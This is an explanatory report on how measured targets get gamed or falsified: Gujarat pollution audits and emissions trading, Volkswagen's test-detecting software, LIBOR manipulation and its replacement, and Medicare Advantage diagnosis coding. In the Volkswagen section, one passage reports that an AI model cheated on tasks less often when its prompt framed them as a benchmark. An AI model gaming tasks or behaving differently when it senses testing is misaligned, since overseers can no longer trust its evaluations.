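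The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and many of them probably remained above the limit. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board's penalties explain why these plants cut the most. Its most severe responses were closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity. These made up less than 10 percent of its actions when its own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, and more than 70 percent when they found one above ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had much more to lose from accurate reports than plants slightly over the limit.

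The size of the pollution effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, noting that those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, though the cost figure omits some of what plants spent to cut pollution.

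### Which change made auditors honest

The trial introduced the changes as a package, and its sample was too small to test them separately, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay started a year later than the rest, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution had been falling under the new rules, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

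The changes also seem to depend on each other. As with rating agencies, the temptation to exaggerate comes from extra fees. Random assignment removes most of it, because auditors cannot win more clients by being lenient. A plant could still offer a bribe, so re-measurement has to make detection likely, and accuracy pay makes detection expensive for the auditor. Without random assignment, auditors would still compete to please plants despite re-measurement, and randomly assigned auditors could not afford the work if the fee were too low.

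The re-measurement depended on engineers who had no stake in the result, because their colleges audited a different class of plants and could never work for the ones being checked. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors, which two years of data cannot rule out.

Plants could also avoid a bad audit result by not submitting an audit. About 30 percent did so each year, despite the threat of closure. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among them under the old rules.

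### Adoption in Gujarat and across India

Gujarat adopted the main changes. According to 3ie, which funded part of the research, the GPCB's leadership approved them in 2012, and its revised audit scheme of January 2015 cited the study. J-PAL reports that software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

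The effect of the statewide scheme is harder to judge than that of the trial, because the scheme has no comparison group. It did not bring full compliance. Researchers surveyed large coal-burning plants in Surat in late 2018 and early 2019 and found that about three in ten exceeded the particulate limit. Those plants were not a sample of the plants under the audit scheme, so the figure is weak evidence of whether auditors had become more accurate.

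India's national rules for environmental audits, introduced on August 29, 2025, also assign auditors at random, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails if the official gives written reasons and a senior civil servant approves. The students object that this makes the audits advisory. An official's second measurement could be a useful check, but an official with discretion could also use the rule to protect a favoured company. Outsiders may find this hard to detect, because the rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, the engineers who took second measurements chose readings at random and had no power over the plant.

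### A market based on continuous readings

Some of the same researchers later worked with the GPCB on a different approach, continuous monitoring. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 318 large plants in Surat from September 2019 to April 2021, with a long break during the COVID-19 lockdown. All the plants had to install devices in their chimneys that measured particulates continuously.

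In an earlier randomised trial, plants that installed the monitoring devices polluted as much as plants that did not. Under Indian law, only a sample taken in person could justify a penalty, so a bad reading from a device had little consequence for the plant.

The new trial put 162 of the plants into a market where they needed permits to cover their measured emissions. The GPCB capped the group's total emissions, at first at 280 tons a month and later at 170. It gave away permits for 80 percent of the cap and auctioned the rest. Each permit allowed one kilogram of particulates, and plants could trade them. A plant that ended a period of four to six weeks without enough permits paid a fine of twice the maximum permit price for each kilogram it was short. The GPCB took the fine from a deposit the plant had made in advance. In the first period, one plant paid 652,000 rupees, more than ten times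 what the permits would have cost.

Missing data threatened to become the new loophole, because plants often failed to transmit readings and blamed their internet connections. The GPCB began to fill the gaps with high values, which it raised as more data went missing. "Suddenly, everyone's monitors started working," Michael Greenstone told Think Global Health. A plant in the audit trial could hide its pollution by not reporting, but in the market, failing to report cost a plant more than reporting honestly.

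Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than plants under the ordinary rules, and Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading cut the cost of reaching any given level of pollution by 11 percent. Plants held enough permits in 99 percent of cases, while only 66 percent had met the ordinary limit before the trial. The two rates measure different things, since a dirty plant can comply with the market's rules by buying permits. Part of the fall in emissions came from the cap, which turned out to be stricter than the ordinary rules, and the GPCB then tightened it further.

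Another reason for caution is that the main estimate of emissions relies on the same devices that determined each plant's bill. Plants in the market gained more than other plants from a device that read too low, so, unlike the engineers' surprise visits, these readings are not an independent check. But the market's fines were automatic and grew with each extra kilogram, so every plant had a reason to pollute less, whereas under the audit scheme only the worst polluters had much to fear.

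### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

A surprise visit can catch both an auditor who invents readings and a plant that cuts its pollution only for the audit. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters harder on those days. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to run their emissions controls harder during tests.

In the standard American emissions test, a car stands indoors with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule is public because manufacturers need to know what their cars must pass, but this also makes the test easy to recognise. According to the official violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been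 running and the air pressure. On rollers, for example, a car can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the steering wheel.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues examined the code. Official tests follow a fixed schedule of speeds, which determines how far the car should have travelled at each moment. The software compared the distance covered so far with stored profiles of these tests, and kept the emissions controls at full strength as long as the distance matched a profile. Once the car strayed from every profile, the software treated the trip as road driving and switched to weaker controls.

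Volkswagen had a commercial reason to weaken its cars' emissions controls outside the laboratory. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and harm the lungs. Removing these gases from the exhaust can take extra fuel or a fluid that the owner has to refill, and it can reduce performance. Weakening the controls on the road let the company sell cars that were clean in laboratory tests but more economical or convenient to drive.

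Volkswagen's cheating was illegal, but it counts as gaming rather than tampering because the laboratory's reading was accurate. Repeating the test in another laboratory would have given the same result. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often when its prompt described the task as a benchmark, so, like the cars, it behaved differently when given cues about testing. However, Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the cars to do this, and nobody is known to have done so for the model.

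### Discovery on the road

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, in a project for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it in most of the road driving tested.

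The road tests did not prove intent, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults. It recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested them again and still found high emissions. The company confessed only after federal and Californian officials refused to certify its 2016 models for sale without an explanation, according to Scientific American.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. The first notice covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their nitrogen oxide emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard, which was 0.07 grams per mile. A car driven 10,000 miles a year could therefore have emitted as much as 28 kilograms of nitrogen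 oxides instead of 0.7.

### Road tests in Europe

The British, German and French governments then tested almost 150 diesel models from their own markets in real driving. About 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. On average they emitted more than six times the limit.

Most of these cars could pass with simpler methods than Volkswagen's software. European law banned defeat devices, which weaken the emissions controls under normal driving conditions, but allowed exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. Many manufacturers openly reduced the controls in cool weather and claimed this exception. The laboratory test took place at 20 to 30 degrees Celsius, so a car could pass with its controls at full strength and then run with weaker controls for much of a northern European year. Contag and colleagues found another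 simple method in the Fiat 500X. It cut back its emissions controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, by which time the laboratory test, which lasted just under 20 minutes, would have ended.

In September 2017, the European Union added a road test to its approval process, in which a car carrying a portable analyser drives for 90 to 120 minutes in town, in the country and on the motorway. The laboratory limit for a modern diesel car is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The law allows a multiple of that limit on the road, at first to give manufacturers time to adapt and later to allow for errors in the portable equipment.

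| New models from | Multiple of laboratory limit | Road limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

A car that emitted six times the laboratory limit would produce 480 milligrams per kilometre, nearly three times even the first of these road limits. To pass, manufacturers had to fit better equipment or make fuller use of what was already there, and diesel cars approved under the road test emit much less nitrogen oxide in traffic than earlier models. The test was not the only cause of this drop. The scandal also led to lawsuits and threats of city driving bans, and in 2020 the EU's highest court narrowed the exception for protecting the engine.

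The road test still leaves gaps. It applies only between −7 and 35 degrees and at altitudes up to 1,300 metres, and it excludes very aggressive driving. Because the trip lasts at least 90 minutes, the first few minutes after a cold start count for little, even though emissions controls work worst then and many city journeys end soon after. Manufacturers know these limits and could still tune a car to them, but the test covers far more of normal driving than a single schedule on rollers.

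Approval tests also take place before a car goes on sale, and the manufacturer knows about them. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* argues that regulators need rigorous tests outside the approval process as well. Since September 2020, EU countries have had to check vehicles already on the market, but they must check only one for every 40,000 newly registered, and only some of the checks cover emissions. Older diesels still pollute more per kilometre than newer ones. Manufacturers could sell cars without a road test until September 2019, and many of those cars will stay in use for years.

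## The LIBOR interest rate and its replacement

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was for decades the world's most widely used interest rate benchmark, a published figure that contracts use to set payments. A company might borrow at LIBOR plus 2 percent, for example, so that its interest rose and fell with LIBOR. The goal was to measure what large banks paid to borrow from each other without collateral. The proxy was an average of banks' own statements of what they would have to pay, whereas the laboratory that tested Volkswagen's cars measured real exhaust.

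HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR*, a discussion paper published in August 2012, estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion used the rate. Most were interest rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays a variable rate such as LIBOR. Both parties calculate their payments on a sum that they never exchange. The $300 trillion counts those sums, so the money at stake was far smaller.

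### How banks set the rate

Shortly after 11 a.m. each working day, banks told the British Bankers' Association, their trade body, the rate at which they could borrow if they asked other banks for offers and accepted one. They gave rates for up to ten currencies and 15 loan periods. Until 2011, 16 banks gave rates for the dollar. Thomson Reuters calculated LIBOR by dropping the four highest and four lowest of these and averaging the other eight.

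Suppose the 16 honest answers are 5.00, 5.01 and so on up to 5.15 percent. The middle eight run from 5.04 to 5.11, and LIBOR is 5.075. Now suppose the bank at 5.11 submits 4.90 instead.

| Submissions | Four lowest, dropped | Middle eight | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5.00, 5.01, 5.02, 5.03 | 5.04 to 5.11 | 5.075% |
| One bank submits 4.90 | 4.90, 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 | 5.03 to 5.10 | 5.065% |
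| Two banks submit 4.90 | 4.90, 4.90, 5.00, 5.01 | 5.02 to 5.09 | 5.055% |

The false answer is excluded from the average, but it pushes 5.03 into the middle group in place of 5.11. This lowers LIBOR by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. Submitting 4.00 would have had no greater effect, so dropping the extremes limits what one lying bank can do. If the bank at 5.10 also lies, the effect doubles.

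One basis point on $100 billion of three-month contracts is worth $100 billion × 0.0001 × ¼, or $2.5 million. Real gains could be much smaller. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025) describes a day in 2005 when Deutsche Bank submitted a false figure of 4.295 percent instead of 4.29 after an email from traders with about $15 billion of one-month contracts. The other seven banks in the middle group had all submitted 4.29, so LIBOR came out at 4.29063, which was worth about $7,800 to the traders.

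### Requests from traders

Barclays' traders routinely emailed requests for particular LIBOR submissions to the bank's submitters, the employees who chose its daily figures. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), the British financial regulator's case against the bank, counts at least 173 such requests for dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009. Some traders hoped that Barclays would be "kicked out" of the average, because they understood a dropped submission could still move it. One submitter set a calendar reminder to lower the three-month rate.

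In March 2006 a trader with about $80 billion of contracts due to reset asked for a low three-month rate. The submitter replied that Barclays would submit 4.90, although 4.91 was "what I should be posting". A one-basis-point change by one bank could move the average by at most an eighth of a basis point, which would have been worth $250,000 on that position.

The regulator compared 111 of the dollar requests with the rates Barclays submitted. About 70 percent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 percent were not, and the rest were unclear. Some would have matched by chance, but the submitters' replies leave little doubt that they often complied.

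### Looking healthy in the financial crisis

Banks' treasury departments had a different motive, which was to protect their banks' reputations. Each bank's answer became public the same day, and a high figure suggested that other banks did not trust that bank. In September 2007 Bloomberg published an article asking what was wrong at Barclays, whose submissions were among the highest. Senior managers worried about the publicity, and less senior managers told submitters to keep the bank's figures closer to those of other banks.

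On November 29, 2007, a Barclays submitter wanted to submit 5.50 percent for one-month dollar LIBOR, when Barclays saw an offer of 5.60 in the market. Managers overruled the submitter, and the bank submitted 5.30. Barclays believed other banks were understating their borrowing costs by even more. Its own three-month dollar submissions were still among the four highest, or tied with them, on 89 percent of days from September 2007 to the end of 2008.

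Dropping the highest and lowest figures offers little protection against this kind of misreporting. If every bank understates its borrowing costs by 0.10 percentage points, the average of the middle eight also falls by 0.10 points. A bank that answers honestly will probably land in the top four, where its figure is dropped from the average but still makes the bank look weak.

### Penalties and the Supreme Court's decision

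In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay $453 million to British and American authorities (Gandel, 2012, *Barclays settles allegations that it manipulated key lending rates*). The largest part was a $200 million penalty from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, for both the traders' requests and the false reports meant to protect the bank's reputation (CFTC, 2012).

Prosecutors had less success against individuals. Britain's Serious Fraud Office charged 20 people over LIBOR and its euro equivalent, EURIBOR. Juries convicted seven, two pleaded guilty, and 11 went free. Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives at UBS and Citigroup, was sentenced to 14 years in prison in 2015. His sentence was later cut to 11 years, and he served five and a half.

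In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader. Hayes admitted asking submitters for figures that would help his trades, but said he wanted them to stay within the range of rates at which the bank could borrow. The trial judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be honest. The Supreme Court held that a submission was an opinion, and that the jury had to decide whether the submitter really held it.

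The court saw "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either man. It did not find that traders had left LIBOR alone, or that influencing the rate for profit was acceptable. According to IFR, a financial news service, prosecutors decided that a retrial would not be in the public interest. The court's ruling also left the penalties against the banks in place. The case against Barclays, for instance, was that it had failed to observe proper standards of market conduct, which the regulator could establish without proving that a submitter had lied.

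It is tampering to submit a rate that nobody at the bank believes, but closer to gaming to pick the most profitable of several honest estimates. Because LIBOR relied on opinion, the two were hard to tell apart. One Barclays submitter admitted moving figures by a basis point or two to suit the traders, but thought the bank could still have borrowed at those rates. The Financial Services Act 2012 made it a specific crime in Britain to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement in the setting of a benchmark. Prosecutors still have to show that the statement was false or misleading, which is easier if the benchmark relies on facts.

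### Making manipulation expensive

A false LIBOR submission cost a bank nothing unless somebody caught it. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) analyses benchmarks calculated from real trades, where moving the price costs money. For example, a trader who wants to push an interest rate up has to borrow at more than the going rate, losing money on the loan.

Suppose the benchmark is the size-weighted average rate on all of a day's loans, which total V. A trader has contracts that earn the benchmark rate on a sum R, and borrows an amount s at z above the market rate. This raises the benchmark by about zs/V, so the contracts gain about Rzs/V, while the loan costs an extra zs. The manipulation is profitable only if the trader's position, R, is larger than the day's total lending, V. With a $100 billion position, each extra dollar spent on the loan brings in $200 if the day's lending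 is $500 million, but five cents if it is $2 trillion.

Duffie and Dworczak derive a similar condition in a more general model. A benchmark can rule out all manipulation only if

R ≤ γ × n × E[s],

where R is now the largest position any trader might hold, n is the number of trades and E[s] is their average size. The factor γ measures how reliably a distorted trade loses money. It is close to 1 in an open market, where others quickly take up a mispriced offer, and lower in an opaque one. Duffie and Dworczak note that lending between banks was tiny compared with the contracts that used LIBOR, so a LIBOR calculated from real loans would probably have failed this test as well.

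Each trade's weight also matters. If a trade of size s has weight f(s), manipulation pays whenever R × f(s) is greater than γs. Small trades must count for very little because they are a cheap way to move the price. Duffie and Dworczak cite a report that oil traders would offer a small amount at a loss to lower a published price and then buy shiploads at that price. Large trades should count for more, but only up to a limit, because otherwise the traders with the most to gain would make enormous trades and dominate the benchmark.

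These protections make the benchmark less accurate. In the model, an honest small trade is as informative as an honest large one, so giving small trades less weight wastes information. The table shows an example with ten traders, where the error is the average squared gap between the benchmark and the true value. The first row follows from the model's assumptions.

| Weighting | Traders who manipulate | Error |
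|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, if everyone were honest | 0% | 0.100 |
| Most accurate weights | 28% | 0.142 |
| In proportion to size, up to a cap | about 24% | 0.149 |
| In proportion to size, no cap | about 7% | 0.190 |

More than a quarter of traders manipulate the most accurate benchmark, while the benchmark with the least manipulation has an error a third higher. A cap on the weight given to large trades works only if the administrator can add up each trader's deals. Otherwise a trader can avoid the cap by splitting one large trade into several small ones, and the best choice is to weight trades by size without a cap.

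The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and the model leaves out most collusion. Two banks that lend to each other at a false rate can share the gains, because one bank's loss on the loan is the other's profit. The published version, Duffie and Dworczak's *Robust benchmark design* (2021), identifies the only linear formula that withstands one form of collusion.

Basing benchmarks on real trades has not always prevented manipulation. By February 2017 the CFTC had fined dealers $5.29 billion over several benchmarks, including foreign exchange rates calculated from trades around 4 p.m. in London and a swap rate calculated from prices at which dealers had to be willing to trade. In the swap case, a broker asked how much "ammo" Deutsche Bank's traders had for moving the price, presumably meaning how much money they were prepared to lose.

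### From LIBOR to SOFR

Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR. HM Treasury's final report, *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), concluded that replacing the rate would risk financial instability and mass litigation. The report recommended that banks check their submissions against real transactions, and that the administrator wait three months before publishing each bank's figures, so that a high figure would no longer cause immediate alarm.

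There were too few transactions to check banks' LIBOR submissions against. US officials estimated that major banks borrowed only about $500 million in the three-month dollar market on a typical day. Random re-measurement, which had helped in Gujarat, was of little use because there was often no loan to measure. Banks also became reluctant to submit figures that might expose them to penalties and lawsuits. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said the regulator would not compel banks to keep submitting figures after 2021.

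American regulators and banks had by then chosen the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) to replace dollar LIBOR. SOFR measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury securities. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published it since April 2018 as a volume-weighted median, the rate at or below which half of the money was lent. A trade far above the median therefore raises it no more than an equally large trade slightly above it. The underlying loans totaled about $800 billion a day at first and more than $2 trillion by late 2024, roughly 4,000 times the estimate for three-month bank borrowing.

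Panels of banks stopped setting LIBOR for sterling, yen, euros and Swiss francs at the end of 2021, and for the dollar on June 30, 2023. A few dollar rates, calculated by formula from SOFR-based rates, continued until September 2024 for contracts that were hard to amend. The switch took 11 years from the Barclays settlement, partly because each user had a reason to stay with the benchmark everyone else used. HM Treasury's final report had found no noticeable fall in LIBOR's use even after the scandal.

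### Complaints about SOFR

SOFR is based on loans backed by Treasury securities, so it leaves out the risk that a bank will fail. In March 2020, companies rushed to borrow. SOFR fell almost to zero after the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, while three-month dollar LIBOR ended the month at about 1.45 percent. A bank that has promised companies credit at a rate linked to SOFR can therefore earn less just as its own funding becomes more expensive. For old contracts tied to three-month LIBOR, US rules added 0.26161 percentage points to SOFR, the median gap between the two rates over five years, but that addition does not grow in a crisis.

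Some banks wanted a benchmark that still included credit risk, and Bloomberg published one called BSBY. In 2023 the international body of securities regulators warned that such rates could repeat LIBOR's central weakness, a thin market supporting a much larger volume of contracts. Bloomberg ended BSBY in November 2024.

SOFR can also jump at the end of a quarter, when some banks cut back their lending to make their balance sheets look smaller on reporting dates. It rose from about 2.5 percent to 3 percent on the last trading day of 2018. The effect is small for most borrowers because their contracts average SOFR over a month or more. A half-point jump that lasts one day adds about 0.006 percentage points to a three-month average.

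No regulator is publicly known to have found manipulation of SOFR. The size of the underlying market makes it plausible that none has occurred, but the lack of a case is weak evidence. At Barclays, more than seven years passed between the earliest requests to skew LIBOR submissions that the regulator found and the bank's penalty. The risk may be greater for Term SOFR, a forward-looking version that the exchange operator CME calculates from futures prices. The committee that chose SOFR recommended limits on Term SOFR's use in derivatives, partly to keep those contracts from outgrowing the futures market on which Term SOFR is based.

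## Paying health insurers by recorded diagnoses

The US government pays private health insurers more when they report more diagnoses, and a diagnosis, like a bank's estimate of its borrowing costs, often involves judgement. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. In 2025, 55 percent of eligible members had private plans, and the government will pay those plans about $615 billion in 2026, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

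Insurers receive a fixed sum for each member, regardless of how much care that person uses. If the sum were the same for everyone, an insurer could profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, therefore multiplies a base payment by a risk score. The average score in traditional Medicare is 1, and people likely to need expensive care have higher scores. The goal is to pay insurers according to how sick their members are, and the proxy is the set of diagnoses that insurers report.

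### One patient's score

KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organisation, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His plan has a base payment of $12,000 a year. Each of his characteristics has a weight, which CMS estimated from spending in traditional Medicare. The last column shows what happens if the insurer reviews his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity.

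| Part of the calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | – | 0.186 |
| Total | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Divided by 1.067 | 0.969 | 1.143 |
| After a 5.9% cut | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Yearly payment | $10,943 | $12,911 |

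Dividing by 1.067 corrects for the growth of scores in traditional Medicare since CMS estimated the weights. Congress requires the 5.9 percent cut because private insurers record more diagnoses. (KFF prints 0.336 for heart failure, but its total adds up only with 0.360.) With the new diagnosis, the insurer receives another $1,968 a year, or 18 percent more, even if it spends nothing on treating the man's obesity.

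### Fuller records, aggressive recording and fraud

Some extra diagnoses are real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out because their fees depend mainly on the procedures they perform. Recording these conditions need not be gaming or tampering. Aggressive recording is gaming, and includes searching old records for conditions that nobody is treating or choosing the more serious of two defensible labels. Fraud, which is tampering, means reporting conditions that the insurer knows the patient's record does not support. Researchers use "coding intensity" for the combined effect of all three, so a high figure does not by itself show that an insurer broke the law.

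Even accurate records can lead to overpayment. Suppose that 1,000 people in traditional Medicare include 200 with a condition that raises their yearly costs from $8,000 to $12,000, and that doctors record only half of these cases. The 100 recorded patients cost $12,000 each. The other 900 people cost $8,444 on average, because they include the 100 unrecorded patients. CMS would therefore pay insurers $8,444 for each member, plus $3,556 for each member with the diagnosis. A private insurer that has 1,000 identical members and correctly records all 200 cases would receive $9.16 million, 4 percent more than the $8.8 million those members would cost traditional Medicare.

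Laboratory tests give some idea of how much of the difference comes from recording rather than health. MedPAC describes a study that used test results and medical records and found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, although diabetes was. Another study found that, in the data that determine payment, obesity appeared 96 percent more often in Medicare Advantage and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often. For these conditions, most of the gap must come from recording. Many of the additional diagnoses could still be correct, since traditional Medicare's claims leave out real cases.

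Aggressive recording is easier to see in diabetes diagnoses. Under an earlier version of the scoring model, Medicare paid insurers more for diabetes with complications. Private insurers reported uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did and complicated diabetes far more often. The plans that coded most heavily reported acute complications twice as often as traditional Medicare did for similar people.

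### The size of the gap

In 2021 the average risk score was 1.26 in Medicare Advantage and 1.07 in a comparable group in traditional Medicare, a difference of 0.19, or about 18 percent, according to *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) in the Annals of Internal Medicine. The study estimates that this difference brought insurers an extra $33 billion that year, 42 percent of which went to UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth's average score was 0.28 higher than it would have been under traditional Medicare's coding habits, while Kaiser Permanente's was only slightly higher. Differences in members' health may have affected these estimates.

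MedPAC compares insurers' members with people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes) and residence in an institution such as a nursing home. It assumes that the two groups are equally sick on average and attributes any remaining gap in scores to coding. Its estimate for 2021 is lower, at $21 billion. For 2024, it finds that members' scores were 14 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Among the ten largest insurers, scores ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it.

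Other methods relax the assumption that the two groups are equally sick. Researchers who followed people as they moved from traditional Medicare into private plans estimated a gap of 18.6 percent for 2021. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) uses each plan's death rate to infer how sick its members are, since an insurer cannot change a death rate by reporting more diagnoses. With data from 2014, it finds an average gap of 8.4 percent and a range of 3.4 to 12.7 percent among the eight largest insurers. A plan whose good care kept its members alive longer could look like a heavy coder under this method. Still, such different approaches all find a substantial gap, which makes it more likely to be real.

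MedPAC projects that Medicare Advantage will cost $76 billion more than traditional Medicare in 2026. Most of that, $57 billion, is because people who choose private plans tend to need less care than their scores predict, even before any extra coding. Coding adds $22 billion, and other differences slightly reduce the total. Perfectly consistent coding would therefore leave most of the overpayment in place.

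### Why competition favours heavy coding

An insurer that codes cautiously can lose customers. Medicare sets a benchmark payment for each area. A plan that offers to provide care for less receives part of the difference as a rebate, which it can spend on extras such as dental care. MedPAC gives an example of three plans with the same members, who cost each plan $900 a month.

| Plan | Quality rating | Risk score | Monthly rebate per member |
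|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 stars | 0.97 | $15 |
| B | 3.5 stars | 1.03 | $52 |
| Z | 5 stars | 0.97 | $49 |

Plan B differs from Plan A only in recording more diagnoses, but its rebate is more than three times as large. It also has more to spend on extras, such as dental benefits, than Plan Z, which earns a bonus for quality. People who compare dental benefits therefore have a reason to choose Plan B, so insurers that record more diagnoses can gain customers from other insurers even if those customers know nothing about how diagnoses are recorded.

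### Chart reviews and home assessments

In a chart review, an insurer or its contractor searches members' medical records for diagnoses that doctors left off their claims. In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks a member about symptoms and past illnesses, often during a home visit that the insurer arranges. Both can uncover neglected conditions. But MedPAC attributes $24 billion of payments in 2023 to diagnoses that appeared only in chart reviews and $15 billion to diagnoses that appeared only in assessments. In these cases, there was no record that a doctor or hospital treated the condition that year. Together, these payments account for about half of all coding intensity. Home visits produced about a fifth of the assessment money, and the rest came from preventive check-ups such as the annual wellness visit, which traditional Medicare also covers.

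A review meant to correct the record should remove wrong diagnoses as well as add missing ones. KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* (2025) finds that reviews in 2022 added a diagnosis that raised the payment for 17 percent of all members and removed one for just over 1 percent. Kaiser Permanente's reviews added diagnoses for 4 percent of its members and removed them for nearly as many, while UnitedHealth's added them for 23 percent and removed them for less than 1 percent. Missing diagnoses may be more common than false ones, but it seems unlikely that UnitedHealth's records contained so few false diagnoses that raised its payments.

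Insurers can also share the gains with doctors. MedPAC describes a working paper on physicians who joined corporate primary care practices, many of which receive a share of the insurer's payment. The scores of their Medicare Advantage patients rose by 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five. The patients had probably not become much sicker, because they did not use more care and separate scores based on their prescriptions did not rise.

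### The flat cut, audits and lawsuits

The 5.9 percent cut is simple and hard to evade, but it is too small on average and treats every insurer alike. MedPAC projects that scores in 2026 will be about 10 percent too high before the cut and about 4 percent too high after it. Eliminating the excess would take a total cut of 9.3 percent. CMS can impose a larger cut than the legal minimum but never has.

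Raising the flat cut would also make it more unfair. An insurer whose coding matches traditional Medicare's already loses 5.9 percent, while one whose scores are 20 percent too high still comes out about 13 percent ahead. In 2024 about half of insurers, with 16 percent of members, coded so little that the cut left them underpaid, and the easiest way for them to fix this was to code more.

Audits can distinguish between insurers because CMS checks whether patients' medical records support the diagnoses. They cannot recover money for a true diagnosis that traditional Medicare would have missed, so even perfect audits would close only part of the gap. Audits have recovered very little so far. Audits of 2007 payments to 37 groups of plans recovered just $13.7 million because CMS reclaimed money only for the 7,437 people whose records it had checked.

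Suppose CMS checks 201 members of a plan with 50,000 and finds an average overpayment of $1,000. The insurer repays $201,000 if CMS can reclaim money only for those 201 people, but $50 million if CMS can apply that average to the whole plan. CMS adopted a rule in 2023 that let it extrapolate, but the insurer Humana sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in September 2025 because of how CMS had justified the change. CMS has appealed, and it has meanwhile expanded its audits to 355 groups of plans for the 2019 payment year. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* proposes ranking plans by coding intensity so that auditors can concentrate on those ranked highest.

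The Justice Department has pursued several insurers in court, alleging that they used chart reviews to add diagnoses while leaving invalid ones in place. Aetna agreed in March 2026 to pay $117.7 million to settle one such case, according to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026). That is about 0.3 percent of the $38 billion that MedPAC estimates the whole industry gained from coding in 2023. Lawsuits may deter fraud, but they do little to prevent aggressive coding that is legal.

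### The revised scoring model

CMS has had more success by changing which diagnoses earn money. In three steps from 2024 to 2026, it introduced a new version of the scoring model, V28, which dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes that were especially easy to exploit. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026) lists malnutrition and angina among the conditions removed. V28 also gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications, so the more serious label no longer earns more. The new model has a drawback similar to that of a manipulation-resistant interest rate benchmark, because it ignores some real differences between patients.

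Marr and colleagues applied both versions to diagnoses from 2021. Average scores were 5.8 percent lower under V28, but the reduction ranged from almost nothing at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan to 17.9 percent at SCAN, a Californian insurer. Plans that coded more heavily generally lost more, whereas a flat cut would lower every plan's scores by the same percentage.

| Year | Scores above traditional Medicare | Excess after the 5.9% cut | Extra payments |
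|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17% | 10% | $38 billion |
| 2024 | 14% | 8% | $33 billion |
| 2025 (projected) | 12% | 6% | $28 billion |
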